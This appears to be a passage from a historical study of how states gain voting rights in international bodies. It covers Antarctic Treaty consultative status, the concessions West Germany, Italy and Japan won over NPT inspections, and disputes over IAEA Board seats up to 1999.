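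*Demonstration of “substantial research activity” to acquire consultative status* (2016), a study from the British Antarctic Survey, compared the number of beds in each state's Antarctic stations with the number of papers its scientists published. A search of Scopus, a large database of scientific publications, found 13,701 papers from 2011 to 2015 that mentioned Antarctica or the surrounding seas in their titles, abstracts or keywords. The study counted each paper once for every country that had an author on it.

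Output per bed averaged 6.8 papers over the five years but ranged from 0.29 to 41.3. Among most of the larger programmes, states with more beds published more. Argentina, Chile and Russia published much less per bed than these, partly because they run many stations and because Argentina and Chile also house civilian communities. Among the smallest programmes, beds and papers showed no obvious relationship. The Netherlands, which used beds at a British station, had the highest output per bed. The count leaves out scientists who live on ships, which inflates the output per bed of states that rely on ships, but the study's conclusion that beds are an unreliable guide to research still seems sound.

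It then looked for something better. Citations per paper did not distinguish Consultative Parties from other states. The total number of papers did, and so did what the study calls national focus:

national focus = Antarctic papers ÷ all scientific papers from the country × 100%.

The median Consultative Party published 397 Antarctic papers over the five years and had a national focus of 0.181%. Canada and Denmark had no vote, but Canada published 713 papers and Denmark's focus was 0.185%. As a lower benchmark, the study used the Czech Republic, the latest state to gain consultative status (in 2014), which had 153 papers and a focus of 0.149%. Canada, Denmark and Switzerland each published more than that (213 to 713 papers) and had a similar or higher focus (0.147% to 0.185%), though none had a station. The study concluded that the three might have reasonable grounds to claim consultative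 status. It also found that some existing Consultative Parties scored low on both measures.

Counting papers is also an imperfect test, because Article IX requires research "there", in Antarctica, and a scientist can publish on the continent using satellite data or a co-author's fieldwork. A country can publish many papers without working in Antarctica, or run a station that produces very little science. Members have never settled how to weigh publications against stations. In their 1987 guidelines, they asked candidates to describe their past research, plans and institutions, but did not state how much would be enough. New guidelines in 2017 put more emphasis on publications, and Shibata asks whether that was a major departure from the Treaty's test. The Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, the obvious body to assess the quality of a candidate's science, refused to do so because it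 thought the task too political.

### The assessment of 2021

The research requirement also harms science, according to *Legitimacy of the Antarctic Treaty System*, which assessed the system in 2021 using Buchanan and Keohane's criteria. Because states must do research to get a vote, some choose projects that maintain their presence on the continent over ones that would teach them more. States also want their own stations as proof of that presence. Only four of 112 facilities were operated jointly by two states, although cooperation is one of the Treaty's main aims.

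The assessment finds no violation of basic human rights, but it rates the benefits less favourably. Since nobody can know what would have happened without the Treaty, it compares the present with the situation before 1959 and finds little change in the main outcome, because no state owned Antarctica then and none does now. That comparison seems too harsh. If the rival claimants and the two superpowers were drifting towards conflict, keeping things as they were for sixty years was a considerable achievement, and the assessment does credit the Treaty for the early part of it.

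The assessment is more critical of the procedures and calls the result a "collective hegemony". Decisions require consensus, which allowed China and Russia to hold up marine protected areas that most other states wanted. Much of the negotiating is private. Members without votes can attend meetings, but many often stay away, whereas no Consultative Party has missed one since 1983.

Its proposed reforms include majority votes on protected areas, a standing right for all members to attend, and an end to the research requirement. Ending the requirement would remove the reason to do science for show. But if decisions still required consensus, every member of the Treaty would gain a veto, and protected areas would become even harder to create. Dropping the requirement would therefore make sense only together with majority voting, which the Consultative Parties would have to approve by consensus.

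### Three candidates in Hiroshima

According to the Chilean lawyer Ferrada in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, a candidate for consultative status must now show substantial research in Antarctica and be bound by the Environmental Protocol, which came into force in 1998. The existing Consultative Parties must then accept it by consensus, so a single formal objection can block it. He adds that, when judging the research, they now also consider whether the state has a stable national programme, its own means of getting to Antarctica and a record of working with others.

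Belarus applied for consultative status in 2019 and Canada in 2021. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 divided the members, because Russia and Ukraine are both Consultative Parties and Belarus supported Russia. The same year, Russia and China questioned whether Canada did enough research. The two applications were formally separate, but opposition to one made opposition to the other more likely.

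The members recorded their reasons in a report they all approved at the 2024 meeting in Kochi, India. Many saw no prospect of agreement on Belarus "under current political circumstances", and others doubted the quality and range of its science. *The Antarctic Treaty blocked the political initiatives of the Russian Federation*, from Ukraine's National Antarctic Scientific Center, says that 18 states, including Ukraine, blocked Belarus. The centre's director, Evgen Dykyi, cited Belarus's support for the war and its work with institutions in occupied Crimea. He also pointed out that consultative status would give Belarus a veto. This is a reason for caution about any candidate, because each state admitted can then block the rest.

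The report's reasons for refusing Canada were about science. Some members acknowledged Canada's commitment but found too few research and operational activities recorded in the system through which members exchange information. But the Government of Canada's *Canada and the Antarctic* shows that Antarctic papers with Canadian authors rose from fewer than 20 in 1997 to more than 100 after 2020. Nineteen of the 29 Consultative Parties had also missed at least one annual report in the same information exchange system in ten years.

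Shibata thinks the reasoning used to refuse Belarus sets a dangerous precedent. He argues that Article IX gives a state a legal right to take part once it meets the scientific test, which is the only condition. If members can refuse a state for its conduct outside Antarctica, they could later refuse others over human rights or any other alleged breach of the UN Charter. The refusal also treats candidates more harshly than members, since Russia keeps its vote after invading Ukraine while Belarus cannot get one after helping. Ukraine and some European states have tried to find a legal basis in Article X, which requires members to discourage activities in Antarctica that are contrary to the Treaty, but Shibata finds this extremely tenuous. He would limit the precedent to candidates that help one Consultative Party attack another, and he accepts that Ukraine, as the victim, may lawfully withhold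 its agreement.

Ferrada thinks the members acted within the Treaty, because consensus lets them bring politics into how they judge the science. The wording of Article IX favours Shibata, since it makes a state that does the research "entitled" to attend. But a refused candidate has little means of enforcing that right, because it can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice only if the opposing states agree.

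The members met again in Hiroshima from 11 to 21 May 2026. Japan, the host, urged them to judge each application on its own merits. Russia objected that Canada had no dedicated infrastructure in Antarctica and no fully developed national programme. The Netherlands, however, had gained its vote in 1990 without a station. Other members doubted that Belarus's research was accessible enough and that Belarus cooperated with anyone apart from Russia. The Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg* reports that Türkiye, which had also applied, had strong support and seemed to come close to succeeding in private negotiations. A procedural problem delayed Colombia's request until the next meeting.

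None of the candidates gained decision rights. The *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that there was no consensus on Canada, Belarus or Türkiye and encourages all three to keep trying. They can do so in Incheon, South Korea, in May 2027.

### Has anyone lost a vote?

No state has lost consultative status for doing too little research. The only state to leave the list is East Germany, at reunification in 1990. Pannatier counted 26 Consultative Parties in 1994. Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic have qualified since, which makes 29, the number Ferrada gives for 2026.

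The twelve original signatories could not lose their status in this way, since it never depended on research. For the other 17, the condition in Article IX still applies, but members have never agreed on a procedure for checking it. As noted in the 2016 study, removing a state's status would need consensus, so the state under review would have to agree to its own removal. The Antarctic members have neither a published formula nor an outside body to settle disputes, both of which the International Labour Organization had when it replaced Switzerland with India.

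The activity test nonetheless led states to pay for expeditions and stations before they had a vote. Although members applied it unevenly, it also let 18 states that had not negotiated the Treaty gain a vote. The test gave the Consultative Parties a partial answer to the charge that they were a closed club. But once a state has a vote, nothing obliges it to keep up the work that earned it. Twenty-nine states decide whether a new candidate has done enough, and any one of them can refuse.

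## 1965 to 1980: what industrial states received for accepting nuclear inspection

Through most of the 1960s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected mainly states that had taken its help or whose suppliers insisted on inspection. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), negotiated between 1965 and 1968, required every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspection. West Germany, Italy and Japan had some of the largest nuclear industries in that group, and they delayed ratification for years while they won concessions. West Germany and Italy also gained designated seats on the IAEA's Board, which the outgoing Board fills without an election, about two years before they ratified the Treaty. If any states traded nuclear inspection for decision rights in this period, these two are the most likely to have done so.

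### Inspection for some

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. This rule is status-based, and no state can qualify later. India exploded a device in 1974 and stayed outside the group.

Every member except the five nuclear-weapon states promises not to acquire nuclear explosives. Under Article III, it also accepts IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, at home or under its control elsewhere. The Treaty does not require the five to admit inspectors. All members, including the five, promise not to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will cover the material.

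In *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1980), Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official who then chaired the IAEA's Board, calls inspection one of the hardest clauses for states without nuclear weapons to accept. He points out that under the older system, states had accepted limits only in return for assistance, whereas the treaty required them to renounce nuclear weapons and accept permanent inspection as well.

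Soviet opposition was a major reason the treaty exempted the five nuclear-weapon states from inspection. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which led the negotiations for Washington, wrote a classified history of them, and the State Department released a detailed volume of it in 2018. When Romania asked in 1968 for controls on every party, American officials answered that the Soviet Union would not agree to such a treaty.

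The treaty nearly left out compulsory inspection. In December 1967, with several allies still objecting, Deputy Assistant Secretary of State Farley proposed replacing it with a statement that safeguards were desirable. He thought inspection gave only "marginal additional assurance", because inspectors would visit the plants a state declared and miss any it hid. The arms control agency replied that rivals needed evidence about each other, as Egypt did about Israel, and that Moscow would come under pressure to admit inspectors once its allies had done so. Farley lost the argument, but his proposal is a sign of how much leverage the objectors had.

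### Three states with much to lose

West Germany had the most leverage because it was the country the Soviet Union most wanted inspected. According to Goldschmidt, the Soviets' main aim in the negotiation was to verify that West Germany had no nuclear weapons, and in exchange they were willing to let the IAEA inspect their allies.

The West Germans, Italians and Japanese all disliked the Treaty's division of states into two classes. In September 1967 a senior Italian diplomat, Roberto Gaja, told American officials that Italy's constitution prohibited treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. He also expected a commercial handicap, because France was going to stay outside the Treaty and investors might put their nuclear money there if it escaped European controls too. The Americans doubted this. Other industrial states worried that countries with weapons programmes would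 use military research to get ahead in civil technology.

They also feared industrial espionage. An inspector who checks a fuel plant thoroughly learns how it works, and he may come from a country whose firms compete with the plant's owner. Japanese industry was still worried about this when an American team visited in November 1967, even though Japan had already put its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards voluntarily and knew what inspection was like. The fear was probably not just a tactic to win better terms, because Finland, which warmly supported the Treaty, made a similar complaint at the IAEA's General Conference in September 1968. According to the IAEA's *One Hundred and Twentieth Plenary Meeting* (1969), the Finnish delegate said that some existing controls were unessential and to some extent made industrial espionage possible.

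### The right to civil technology

Article IV was meant to address the fear of commercial disadvantage. It declares an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination, and commits members to help one another do so. Goldschmidt describes the treaty as a ban on nuclear explosions that allows everything else, including the stages of fuel production that yield material for bombs.

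West Germany gained a great deal from Article IV of the NPT. In a letter attached to an earlier European treaty, Chancellor Adenauer had renounced making plutonium or enriching uranium above 2.1%. West Germany read Article IV as cancelling those limits. In March 1970, as the NPT came into force, it signed an agreement with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium in centrifuges, and in the same year it started up a pilot plant for plutonium. None of its partners in the earlier treaty objected.

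The right to build such plants did not include a right to be taught how. When Switzerland pressed in 1968 for firm promises of access to technology, Washington instructed its delegates to say that the NPT allowed enrichment plants under safeguards, but that the United States would keep withholding enrichment technology because it was too close to weapons work. Article IV therefore favoured the minority of members, including West Germany and Japan, that already had the engineers and money to develop the technology themselves.

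### Who would do the inspecting

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, already inspected civil nuclear material in West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which belonged to it along with France. These five states wanted the IAEA to accept Euratom's inspections as sufficient, which would have kept inspectors from outside the community off their territory. The Soviet Union called this "self-inspection".

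Much of the dispute was about one sentence. The Soviet draft of September 1967 had each state accept "International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards", which the West Germans took to mean that the IAEA's existing system would apply to them unchanged. On 2 November the Americans proposed that each state promise to accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated and concluded with the IAEA". Under that wording, Euratom could negotiate an agreement for its members that settled how its inspectors and the IAEA's would share the work. The Soviet delegation tried to restore the reference to IAEA safeguards, and some American officials were ready to concede, but the final Treaty uses the November wording.

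The Euratom states asked for an exemption but did not get it. Adrian Fisher, deputy head of the US arms control agency, thought a German note of November 1967 seemed to mean that the IAEA could have no inspectors in the Euratom area at all. He advised the Secretary of State that the United States should not defend that position, since it would rule out inspection in later arms agreements. Euratom was instead treated as the equivalent of a national control system, whose findings the IAEA would verify. That was enough for the West German government to describe the January 1968 draft as "quite remarkable progress".

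The European Commission ruled in June 1968 that member states should let the Treaty enter into force for them only once Euratom and the IAEA had reached a satisfactory agreement. The two organisations signed one in April 1973.

### Where inspectors could go

According to the IAEA's *One Hundred and Twenty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1969), West Germany's delegate told the General Conference in September 1968 that inspectors should follow the flow of nuclear material at "strategic points" and use instruments where possible, so that fewer people would need to enter the plants. At a strategic point an inspector can measure what passes through without seeing the rest of the process. Two days earlier, Japan had asked the IAEA to use simpler techniques, pay for them, and apply them to all states without discrimination.

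The model agreement that the IAEA's Board approved in 1971, known as INFCIRC/153, met many of these wishes. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to the strategic points agreed for each plant and to its records. A state may object to a particular inspector, and it may insist that the IAEA examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises. Paragraph 80 also puts a ceiling on the work. For a plant other than a reactor or sealed store that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the yearly maximum is

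inspector-days = 30 × √*E*,

where *E* is the plant's stock or annual throughput of nuclear material, whichever is larger. The unit is the "effective kilogram", which gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. The ceiling for such a plant is never below 450 days. A plant with 400 effective kilograms can receive up to 600 inspector-days a year, and one with 1,600 can receive up to 1,200. Four times the material brings at most twice the inspection, which suited states that planned to build large plants.

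The model agreement kept a procedure for special inspections beyond the routine limits, but it made routine inspections narrower and more predictable than the Statute, which gave inspectors a right of access at all times. This lowered the cost to industry and the risk to its secrets. It did not fix the weakness Farley had pointed out, since routine inspections still covered only places where a state had declared nuclear material.

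### The voluntary offers

On 2 December 1967 President Johnson announced that the United States would accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The Soviet Union said it would not follow under any circumstances.

Because the two governments alone would decide which sites to exempt, Goldschmidt compared them to a traveller who may choose which of his suitcases the customs officers examine. He also doubted that the IAEA would spend much money or staff on the other sites, where inspection had no practical value.

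The nuclear-weapon states' offers to accept inspection are hard to defend as arms control. A state that may lawfully make bombs has no need to divert uranium from a civil power station, so finding none missing proves almost nothing. But West Germany and Japan had complained that inspectors would see inside their plants and not inside their competitors'. The offers addressed that complaint, because an American fuel manufacturer that admits the IAEA runs the same risk of losing secrets as a German one.

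The diplomatic record suggests governments took the offers in that spirit. In September 1967 Canada told its NATO allies that it could reconsider its objection to unequal inspection if the United States and Britain publicly accepted safeguards on their peaceful activities. Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, called Johnson's announcement "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls", and Italy's president welcomed it at once.

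States welcomed the offers but still had concerns. On 6 December West Germany asked for four further assurances, including that safeguards should be reciprocal, and Italy could not support any of the drafts then under discussion. Japan asked which American plants the IAEA would visit, and Washington replied that it would probably be a representative number. Japan's question mattered because an offer removes a competitor's advantage only if inspectors visit the competitor's plants. The British agreement did not take effect until 1978 and the American one until 1980. French, Soviet and Chinese agreements followed in 1981, 1985 and 1989.

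### A veto for members of the Board

So far the objectors had won lighter inspection and some assurance that their rivals would be subject to it too. The Treaty's amendment rule, Article VIII, offered something closer to a governance privilege. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the Treaty and every other party that sits on the IAEA's Board when the proposal is circulated. It takes effect only after a majority that includes those same states has ratified it, and it binds only the states that have ratified it.

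Any NPT party on the Board can therefore block an amendment to the treaty on its own. An elected member holds this veto only during its term, while a state that the Board designates every year keeps it indefinitely. No member can veto the Board's decisions, so in this one respect a seat gives a state more power under the NPT than under the IAEA Statute.

Italy saw early that the rule was important. In January 1968 it proposed giving the veto to the ten states with the largest nuclear power capacity, built or under construction, instead of to members of the Board. It also wanted the Treaty to come into force only after the same ten had ratified it. This rule would have been activity-based, with a measure anyone could check, and Italy would have qualified. Washington objected that reactors under construction would be hard to define. It was more worried that a few doubtful governments could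 hold up the whole Treaty, and it listed the states that would gain a veto, among them West Germany, Italy, India, Japan, Israel and South Africa. Only West Germany showed any sympathy, and the Americans persuaded Italy to drop the plan.

Board members also had influence over inspection, since the Board approves the IAEA's safeguards agreements. In September 1967 a British ambassador reassured the allies about the coming talks with Euratom by pointing out that Euratom's potential friends had a majority on the Board. A state that expected heavy inspection had good reason to want a permanent seat on it.

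### From five advanced members to nine

Within months of its plan's defeat, Italy was trying to change the Board. A conference of states without nuclear weapons, held in Geneva in August and September 1968, gave Italy an opportunity. Many developing countries there thought the Board represented them badly, and the conference asked the IAEA to review the Board's composition. Under Secretary of State Rostow told the Italian ambassador that changing the Statute would be a mistake. He suggested that Italy might instead become a permanent member of a standing committee that Washington planned to propose. Italy went ahead anyway and got the IAEA's General Conference to pass a resolution asking the Board to study the matter. At the same conference, West Germany said that states which had made considerable progress in nuclear technology should be "permanently represented".

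The Board then had 25 members, and the formula of 1956 still governed its designated seats. As Mayhew recounts, governments spent two years on rival replacements:

- Italy wanted to keep the formula and add four designated and four elected seats.
- Pakistan argued at first that only the states with nuclear weapons could claim permanent seats. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, also proposed reserving seats for them, though not for China.
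- Belgium wanted to award some seats by installed nuclear generating capacity and others by activity in producing and processing fuel.
- Mexico proposed a Board of 34 with no special seats for uranium producers.
- The Soviet Union preferred a smaller Board of 31 that kept the number of globally advanced members at five.

Belgium's plan would have given the IAEA the measurable test of "advanced" that it had lacked since 1956, but the plan won little support. A revised version of the Italian plan, which raised the number of globally advanced members from five to nine, gathered 27 co-sponsors. It was clear which states would benefit, and Czechoslovakia complained that Western Europe would have "undue weight" in the permanent seats. At the General Conference of 1970, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia tried to cut the number to seven and have two of Western Europe's prospective seats filled by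 election. The conference approved the increase to nine by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions.

The amendment took effect on 1 June 1973, and by September West Germany and Italy held designated seats. But the position of designated members as a group weakened. The new formula abolished the separate seats for suppliers, and some regions no longer needed an extra member because one of the nine already came from there.

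| | Before the amendment | September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Globally most advanced members | 5 | 9 |
| Other designated members | 8 | 3 |
| Elected members | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 25 | 34 |
| Designated share of the Board | 52% | 35% |

The enlargement gave industrial states more long-term seats and developing countries more elected seats, which helps explain how a plan that favoured a few rich countries won 54 votes.

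### Were the seats a price for joining?

There is a respectable case that West Germany and Italy were given seats on the IAEA Board in return for accepting inspection. They were the most important European states still outside the NPT, and both had asked for more influence in the IAEA while they bargained over inspection. Rostow's suggestion of a committee place shows that the United States was willing to find Italy a consolation. The United States opposed Italy's move in 1968 but supported the larger Board in 1970. Article VIII of the NPT gave West Germany and Italy a further reason to link Board seats to ratification. Only a party to the Treaty can use a Board seat to veto an amendment, so a designated seat became more valuable to them once they ratified.

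The American records fit a different explanation better. Italy decided to sign the NPT in the summer of 1968, before anyone had promised it a seat. It did so after Washington assured it that the Treaty would not stop the United States from supplying certain nuclear fuel for propulsion, then reversed the decision when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August. The arms control agency believed that West Germany, too, would probably have signed if the invasion had not happened. When the West German delegate asked for permanent representation in September, he based the claim on scientific and industrial progress and did not offer to accept inspection in return. The Soviet delegation made the most open argument linking the Board to the NPT in 1970, but it argued against upsetting the old balance of seats, warning that this might discourage states from joining the Treaty.

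The new rule also did not require designated members to join the NPT. Of the twelve states with designated seats in September 1973, only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada and Australia had ratified it, and of these only Canada and Australia had bound themselves to its inspections. West Germany, Italy and Japan had signed but not ratified, and France, India, Brazil and South Africa were outside the Treaty.

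The arms control agency's history ends in January 1969, so it is not evidence against a private understanding after that date. But what happened can be explained without one. West Germany and Italy had large nuclear industries, which made them worth inspecting and also qualified them as "most advanced" under a formula that dated from 1956.

### What came before ratification

The NPT came into force on 5 March 1970, but West Germany and Italy did not ratify it until 2 May 1975, and Japan not until 8 June 1976, each more than five years after signing. Comparing these dates with those of the concessions helps to show which concessions the three states were waiting for.

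| Concession | Promised or agreed | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| British and American voluntary offers | December 1967 | 1978 and 1980 |
| Right to civil technology | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Designated seats for West Germany and Italy | 1970 | 1973 |
| Limits on routine inspection | 1971 | 1977, for all three states |
| Role for Euratom's inspectors | April 1973 | February 1977 |
| French promise on nuclear exports | 1975 | 1975 |

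Article IV was probably necessary, because West Germany, Italy and Japan were unlikely to sign a treaty that closed off parts of the nuclear industry to them. But it had been in the text since 1968, so it does not explain why they ratified when they did. The voluntary offers had eased the negotiations of 1967. Neither offer was in force when the three countries ratified, so they evidently accepted a promise as enough.

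The agreement with Euratom fits the European dates much better. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified on the same day as West Germany and Italy. The first three gained no designated seats from the enlargement, but they had the same interest in what Euratom's inspectors would be allowed to do, and the Commission had told all five to wait for the agreement. After signing it, they still took two more years to ratify. Goldschmidt says that France removed one of the last obstacles in 1975, when it promised to follow the Treaty's export rules although it had not joined. As a French official, he may have emphasised his own country's part, but the promise did answer Italy's 1967 complaint that a competitor outside the Treaty would have an unfair advantage.

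Japan had held a designated seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors since 1957, so it could not have been waiting for the Board's enlargement before ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1968 it had asked Washington to make sure that members of regional organisations such as Euratom received no better treatment than other states. It negotiated terms comparable to Euratom's with the IAEA in 1975 and ratified the treaty the following year.

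## 1977 to 2026: the dispute over who sits on the nuclear agency's Board

In 1973 the IAEA enlarged its Board and gave West Germany and Italy designated seats. By the time Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1976, other members already found the new Board unfair. In February 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for five more elected seats, three for Africa and two for the IAEA's Middle East and South Asia region. Governments have argued about the Board's membership ever since.

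The sponsors compared the number of IAEA members in each of the Board's eight areas with the number of seats, designated and elected, that the area held. The figures come from the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.2 of the Statute* (1977). Fractions represent seats that rotated between areas.

| Area | IAEA members | Seats on the Board | Seats as a share of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 2 | 100% |
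| Far East | 6 | 2⅓ | 39% |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 7 | 2⅔ | 38% |
| Eastern Europe | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Western Europe | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| Latin America | 19 | 6 | 32% |
| Middle East and South Asia | 16 | 3⅔ | 23% |
| Africa | 25 | 5⅓ | 21% |

States in Africa and in the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average between turns on the Board, while states elsewhere waited less than six. The five extra seats would have raised the share of states with a seat to 33% in Africa and 35% in the Middle East and South Asia. By the sponsors' figures, both areas would then have been slightly better represented than Latin America, although Nigeria said they would still be the worst off. The sponsors also wanted to let elected members serve consecutive terms, as designated members could.

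They also argued that Africa was a major supplier of uranium, and that Iran, Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia were all planning substantial nuclear programmes but had no seat. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Fifth Meeting* (1978), the Philippine delegate told the General Conference that the safeguards budget had grown tenfold since 1970. He said that industrial states had more influence over the Board, which decided how safeguards worked, although inspectors worked mainly in developing countries. His claim about where inspectors worked was becoming outdated, since the agreements covering West Germany, Italy and Japan took effect in 1977. But many developing countries had accepted inspection first, without getting a reserved seat, and were now asking for more say in the rules.

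Britain, Canada, the United States and the Soviet Union opposed the proposal. Britain thought a larger Board would be less efficient, and warned that enlargements of other UN bodies had always ended up bigger than first proposed. Canada said the last amendment was barely three years old and few states had joined the agency since governments negotiated it. The United States did not accept that a fair Board required all states to serve equally often. The Netherlands said the seats reflected a balance between industrial and developing countries, and that the existing inequalities did not justify changing that balance.

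The efficiency argument against enlarging the Board was weak. The governing body of the International Labour Organization had 56 members, and Egypt observed that the IAEA's Board seemed to work better than ever after earlier enlargements. The balance of votes was probably the more serious concern.

### Do money and technology make a Board fair?

In September 1977 the American delegate argued that equity on the Board should take account of technical advancement and financial support as well as geography. Fourteen Board members from North America and Europe paid more than 80% of the IAEA's assessed budget, he said, whereas Africa, together with the Middle East and South Asia, already held nine of the 34 seats. He also complained that some states with important nuclear programmes had less chance of serving than states with hardly any nuclear activity.

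The delegate of Bangladesh replied that the United States "had discovered a new definition of equitable geographical distribution", and that Western democracies did not base representation on wealth. Niger thought it absurd that areas containing the main uranium producers should be unable to make themselves heard. Argentina gave the best answer. It argued that the Statute already rewarded technical advancement through the designated seats, so counting it again when dividing the elected seats would reward the same states twice.

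Belgium conceded that the distribution of seats was slightly unfavourable to the two areas. It defended the status quo, arguing that the most advanced states had "the most weighty responsibilities" and that the IAEA's first task was now to stop the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Belgium thus came close to saying that states earned their seats by accepting inspection. But the advanced states included the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, and none of their voluntary offers to admit inspectors was yet in force.

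The conference asked the Board to consider the matter further. In 1978 the sponsors reduced their request to one seat for each area. According to IAEA records, they said they were not challenging designation, but argued that it existed only to give some states permanent seats and so over-represented those states. Canada still saw no case for a larger Board. The conference again asked the Board to consider the matter further, and repeated the request with small changes in later years.

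### China's seat

In June 1984, after seven years of dispute, the Board agreed to recommend one more designated seat, for China, which had just joined the IAEA. It did so "unanimously and even without any discussion", according to Board records quoted by Mayhew. The General Conference approved the amendment the same year, which raised the number of the world's most advanced members on the Board from nine to ten. China took a seat at once, although the amendment did not take effect until 1990.

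China joined the Board in 1984, but its voluntary offer to admit inspectors did not take effect until 1989. China may have given private assurances in 1984, but the amendment did not make the seat depend on them. Mayhew describes the seat as something China became entitled to by joining the agency.

Neither China's arrival nor the African and Asian proposal required any other state to give up its seat. Canada even cited China's new seat against the proposal, asking whether it was proper to reopen the question of elected seats so soon after creating a designated one.

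### The search for a measure

China's seat was easy to agree on partly because nobody doubted that China was advanced in nuclear technology. For less obvious cases, the Board still had no test of "most advanced", a phrase the negotiators of 1956 had left undefined. Spain proposed one in 1982. The designated seats would go to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, according to information the IAEA had verified. Spain also proposed that the Board set the number of designated and elected seats by dividing the IAEA's membership by an agreed number, so that the Board would grow with the membership.

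Generating capacity is easy to measure, but it leaves out research and uranium mining, and using it to allocate seats rewards countries for choosing nuclear power over other sources of electricity. A seat rule based on AI computing capacity would have a similar problem. Spain also had a stake in the plan, since it had a large nuclear programme and no permanent seat. Developing countries largely ignored the plan and kept asking for their elected seats.

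A later version of Spain's plan proposed a Board of 44. Belgium thought it might be the only way to resolve the dispute, because it kept the "blocking third", without which no reform had any chance. The Soviet Union saw no justification for such a radical change. The United States warned in a 1987 paper that consensus would be harder to reach and administrative costs would rise with 44 members.

In 1988 a working group tried six ways of dividing the seats among the areas: by number of member states, population, nuclear power development, research capability, uranium production and assessed contributions to the budget. It concluded that the exercise showed "the futility of adopting any single factor". Each measure would have favoured different states, with a count of members helping Africa, for example, and a count of contributions helping Europe and North America. The group's only concrete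 result was to open two of the Board's committees to states outside the Board. The General Conference responded by asking the Board to set the group up again (IAEA, *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole*, 1988).

Combining several measures means deciding how much each should count. Three experts, Aamodt, Binner and Böhm, did so in 1989, in a scheme that Belgium circulated six years later and that appears in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995). They gave a state up to seven marks under each of seven headings and multiplied the marks by fixed weights:

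score = 7 × (power and industry + fuel cycle) + 5 × (safety + research) + 3 × (international collaboration + other applications) + uranium production.

The highest possible score under the experts' scheme was 217 points. Uranium production, which had earned some states reserved seats in 1956, could contribute at most 7. Collaboration could contribute up to 21, but that category covered four things, only one of which was a state's technical contribution to safeguards and non-proliferation. A state earned no points merely for admitting inspectors. The experts had taken account of suggestions from countries competing for seats, so the scheme was not wholly independent of the countries likely to benefit from it.

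A consultative group discussed the scheme in 1995 but could not agree on it. The Philippines proposed that only members of the NPT or a comparable treaty should sit on the Board. This rule would have tied seats to inspection for most states, though not for the five nuclear-weapon states. It would also have threatened the designated seat of India, which was outside the NPT.

The Board then asked a group of experts for a list of criteria. The list, printed in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997), had dozens of indicators under seven headings, from the number of power reactors to the use of radiation in agriculture. The experts broadly agreed on which indicators to include but not on how to weight them, so every candidate can stress whatever it does best. They were divided on two items, a state's financial contribution to the IAEA and its record on safeguards and non-proliferation,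 and put question marks beside both.

An addendum to the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) records the Board's response in June 1997. Italy wanted financial contributions to count. India wanted the safeguards heading removed, because both advanced and less advanced states had joined the NPT, so membership did not measure technical progress. India also pointed out that none of the nuclear-weapon states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a country's nuclear material, so the most advanced states would fail a test based on accepting full inspection. India thought a better criterion was whether a state had honoured whatever safeguards agreement it had.

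India had an obvious interest in the outcome, but its reading of the Statute was sound, since the Statute's only criterion is advancement in technology. China said the criteria lacked consensus and should not guide designations. Forty years after the first designations, members still disagreed over whether accepting inspection should even help a state qualify for a designated seat.

### Forty-three seats on paper

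In 1997 the Board's Chairman proposed settling all the disputed questions in one package, but it failed. The package included a Board of 41, the experts' criteria as guidelines, and a list that placed every IAEA member in one of the eight areas. The list put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia, whose members had refused to admit it to their group. To make this easier to accept, the package required Israel to undertake not to seek a seat for four years. The African states and the Middle East and South Asia group wanted to deal with the seats separately from the list. The United States and Britain preferred the existing Board, but would support the package if it was kept whole.

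In October 1999 the General Conference approved a Board of 43, based on a Japanese proposal. The amendment would take effect only if two conditions were met:

- two-thirds of the IAEA's members must accept it, as with any amendment to the Statute;
- the Board must adopt, and the General Conference confirm, a list placing every member in one of the eight areas, in each case by 90% of those voting.

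A demand for more elected seats had turned into an amendment that added five designated seats and three elected ones. Belgium's remark about the blocking third may help explain why. The next table compares the number of designated members with the number of votes needed to block a two-thirds decision, such as the one on the budget, if every member votes.

| Board | Total seats | Designated seats | Votes needed to block |
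|---|---|---|---|
| In 1977 | 34 | 12 | 12 |
| African and Asian proposal, 1977 | 39 | 12 | 14 |
| Reduced proposal, 1978 | 36 | 12 | 13 |
| With China's seat | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Spain's proposal, 1985 | 44 | 20 | 15 |
| Chairman's package, 1997 | 41 | 17 | 14 |
| Amendment of 1999 | 43 | 18 | 15 |

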